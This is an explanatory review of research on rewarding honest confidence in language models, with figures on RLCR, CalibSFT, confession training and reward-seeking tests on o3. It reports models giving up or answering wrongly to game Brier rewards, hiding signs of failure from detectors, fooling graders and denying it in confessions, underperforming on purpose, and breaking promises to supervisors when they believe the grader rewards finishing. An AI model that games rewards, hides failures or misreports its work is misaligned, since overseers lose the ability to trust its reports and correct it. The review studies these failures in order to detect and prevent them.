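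### Confidence reward hacking

The reward for correctness is essential because the Brier penalty measures only whether the model's stated confidence is accurate. Under that penalty alone, a model can get the highest possible score, 0, by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. A model that honestly states its chance q of being right scores −q(1 − q) on average, which is −0.25 when q is 50%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call answering wrongly to get a better score confidence reward hacking.

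It can also happen when the reward includes correctness but gives it too little weight. If the Brier penalty is multiplied by k, an honest model earns on average

q − kq(1 − q)

With k = 1 this is q², as before. With k = 2 it is q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance would earn −0.12 by trying and 0 by giving up. Tan and colleagues show that the reward avoids this problem only if k is at most 1. A logarithmic penalty with the same weight as the reward for correctness is worse, because giving up earns more than trying on any question where the chance of success is below about 65%.

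They tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
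| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did little harm on another, even on problems the model solved only a third of the time. The formula therefore shows when giving up earns more reward, but not whether training will lead a model to give up.

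Giving up on difficult questions could be hard to notice if overall accuracy still rose during training. It also differs from useful abstention, because a user who can easily check answers may want an attempt with a 40% chance of success, and this reward teaches the model to withhold it. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the necessary information should decline to answer or guess with very low confidence.

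They also prove that the penalties for guessing and the rewards for honest confidence belong to the same family. Suppose a grader picks the threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), which favours low values, and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence p is above t. Averaged over these thresholds, a right answer earns the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to p, which is 2p − p². A wrong answer loses the integral of 2t over the same range, which is p². Other weightings of the thresholds give other rewards under which a model gains nothing by misstating its confidence or answering wrongly on purpose. Some of them penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and in the experiments they tended to shift the models' confidence in the expected direction.

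### What honest-confidence rewards have achieved

The next table compares RLCR with other ways of getting a confidence score from Qwen 2.5 7B. The first three columns of figures are for HotpotQA, and the last two are averages over the six other question sets.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
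| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same model, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| The same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the calibration error was still 0.21, so an operator could not rely on the stated percentages. The model's confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about equally well on both, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the others. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about uncertainty in words may help the model's uncertainty estimates carry over to new questions, but they did not establish the cause.

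*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward on factual questions. After training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%. About a third of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%, so many errors moved to the middle of the scale rather than the bottom.

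In a second experiment, researchers trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. A model with a chance q of being right averages 7q − 2 points without the marker and 3.5q with it, so using the marker scores higher on average when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. A right answer still scores more than a wrong one in either case. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that included the marker rose from 38% to 59%. In another test, a system that combined the marker with a probe flagged 88% of wrong answers, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The trained model got about 71% of answers wrong across the six sets, which makes the 83% less impressive.

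### Why stated confidence gets stuck on a few values

Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR and explain why it kept to a few high confidence values. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from the values it tries. If it writes "30%" once in 1,000 attempts, it gets almost no feedback on whether 30% would have been a better estimate. They prove that the less often the model uses a value, the proportionally weaker the push towards or away from it. In one comparison, the trained model's success rate was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

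Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. It has three main steps:

1. Have the model answer each question 50 times and record its success rate.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between that success rate and the response's own result, counted as 1 or 0.
3. Train on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that high values don't dominate.

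If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 tries, its right answers get a confidence target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The average target matches the true success rate of 60%, but the different targets also train the model to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Training uses the confidence targets for every response but the reasoning from only the right ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues report that this preparation improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar.

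Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid written percentages altogether. They set aside two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and read the probability that the model gives each of them at a fixed place after its answer:

confidence = P(high) ÷ [P(high) + P(low)]

If the two probabilities are 3% and 1%, the confidence is 75%. The calculation resembles P(True), but here the researchers train the model to make the result accurate.

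This readout can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the models' written confidence had effectively fewer than ten distinct values, even after training with calibration rewards, so many right and wrong answers shared the same score. The readout is also a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can compute how to change them to reduce the error. With a written number, the model has to try different values and learn from the reward each one gets. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than competing methods on mathematics and programming.

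### Detector scores in the reward

Developers might also lower a model's reward whenever a separate failure detector predicts an error. The model can then raise its reward by failing less or by showing fewer signs of failure. Experiments, including one in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), have produced models that scored higher with their grader without performing better.

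The detector's own figures can't show which of these has happened. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 1,000 tasks and a detector flags 180 of those failures. After training, it flags only 90.

| | Failures | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| After, if the model fails less | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After, if it shows fewer signs | 200 | 90 | 110 |

The reward improves equally in the last two rows, but in the last row the model is no better than before and the number of missed failures has risen more than fivefold. Developers can distinguish the two cases only by checking the outcomes of tasks that the detector did not flag.

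### Confessions with their own reward

OpenAI's post describes a way to reward a model for honesty. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave its answer, OpenAI then asked it for a "confession" that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed them, and described any uncertainties. A separate grader scored the confession for honesty, and that score never affected the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to a shortcut without losing any points it had earned by taking it.

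Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases rather than of failures, so the share of failures left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

OpenAI also trained a model with a deliberately weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The answers' apparent accuracy rose, but their true accuracy, as judged by a stronger grader, fell. The confessions still became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed nearly every time it failed to follow the instructions.

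Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might learn to cheat on a task but confess honestly. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while an attempt to fool the grader has a 50% chance. Trying to fool the grader then earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can instead point to exactly what it did wrong, which the confession grader can easily check. If that grader accepts such an admission 90% of the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average.

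The argument depends on these probabilities. If a false denial succeeded 95% of the time, the incentive would favour denial over confession. False denials are more likely to succeed when failures are subtle, because checking a claim that nothing went wrong can take as much work as checking the whole answer. Confessions could therefore work well for obvious shortcuts but less well for failures the grader cannot recognise.

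Confessions are also less useful for honest mistakes, because a model that is confident in a false fact won't report it as an error. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, for example when the model didn't recognise that it had made an error.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training. The training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, it became more likely to name the instruction it had broken, rather than say it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, which gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say why.

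A monitor can also read the model's written reasoning. In many tests, a monitor that read only this reasoning did better than one that used confessions, though adding confessions helped in some cases. Some of the tests measured the influence of hints or biases, which confession training does not target. Barak and colleagues consider the two methods complementary. Written reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, and in OpenAI's experiments confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

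### Detectors kept out of training

Another way to protect a detector is to leave its score out of the reward, so that training doesn't directly reward the model for changing the signals the detector uses. Ordinary training can still change those signals by accident. Developers can also bring back some of the pressure to change them indirectly, for instance by training several versions of a model and always keeping the one that the detector rates best.

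The separate classifier in the table of RLCR results shows that training for correctness did not remove every sign of failure from the model's answers. After training Qwen 2.5 7B for correctness, Damani and colleagues labelled its answers right or wrong and trained a second copy of the original model to predict the labels. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA with a calibration error of 0.07, even though the first model's stated confidence had become worthless.

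A linear probe on the trained model's last layer did worse, with AUROCs of 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on the other datasets. The last layer may be a poor place to look, as Azaria and Mitchell found, so the signal could still be present elsewhere in the network. The classifier's AUROC also fell on the other datasets, to 0.58. The classifier avoided the incentive problem but not the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and it required training and running a second large model.

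Any training can change the signals, so after each substantial update developers need to refit the detector on the updated model's answers and test it on a separate random sample with known outcomes. In the earlier example, a random sample of 200 tasks would contain about two missed failures if the model had improved, but about 22 if it had only learned to show fewer signs of failure. A few hundred labels are enough to detect a change this large.

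The labels used to refit a detector have to come from something more reliable than the grader used in training, because a detector fitted to the original grader's scores would reproduce that grader's mistakes. OpenAI discovered the fall in true accuracy only because a stronger grader checked the answers. Developers could check a program with new tests that played no part in the reward, or compare a decision with lasting consequences to what happened months later.

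### Models that learn what the grader wants

Honest reports are most useful if they stay honest outside training. They may not if a model learns to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, instead of what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model acts the same way as one that does what its developers intended.

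To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents that made opposite claims. For example, one copy's documents might say that the grader rewards honesty, and the other's that it rewards finishing the task by any means. If the copies then behaved differently, the belief must have influenced their behaviour. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

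They applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
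|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Fourteen coding evaluations showed the same overall trend, though it was stronger in some than in others. In these evaluations, the documents described harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. As training continued, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set users' preferences against developers', so the models had not simply become more responsive to any belief.

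The test is artificial because the beliefs are invented, but the versions of o3 came from a real development run, and nobody had trained them to please graders. They are therefore better evidence about ordinary training than the paper's other main experiment, in which the researchers deliberately trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit its graders. In that experiment, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 figures still don't show how the released model behaves, because OpenAI gave it additional safety training that these versions didn't receive.

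Models without planted beliefs also show signs of the tendency. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of the records from tests designed to reveal the tendency. They also cite Anthropic's finding that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. These remarks are suggestive, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine what it does, so the researchers measured changes in behaviour.

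The tests covered coding style and promises, but not whether a model's stated confidence depends on its beliefs about grading. If it does, rewarding honest confidence could make the model's estimates accurate on tasks that resemble training but unreliable where it doesn't expect to be checked. More training of the same kind might not correct this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards already scores well. Developers could check for this by comparing stated confidence with actual outcomes on ordinary tasks that don't look like tests.
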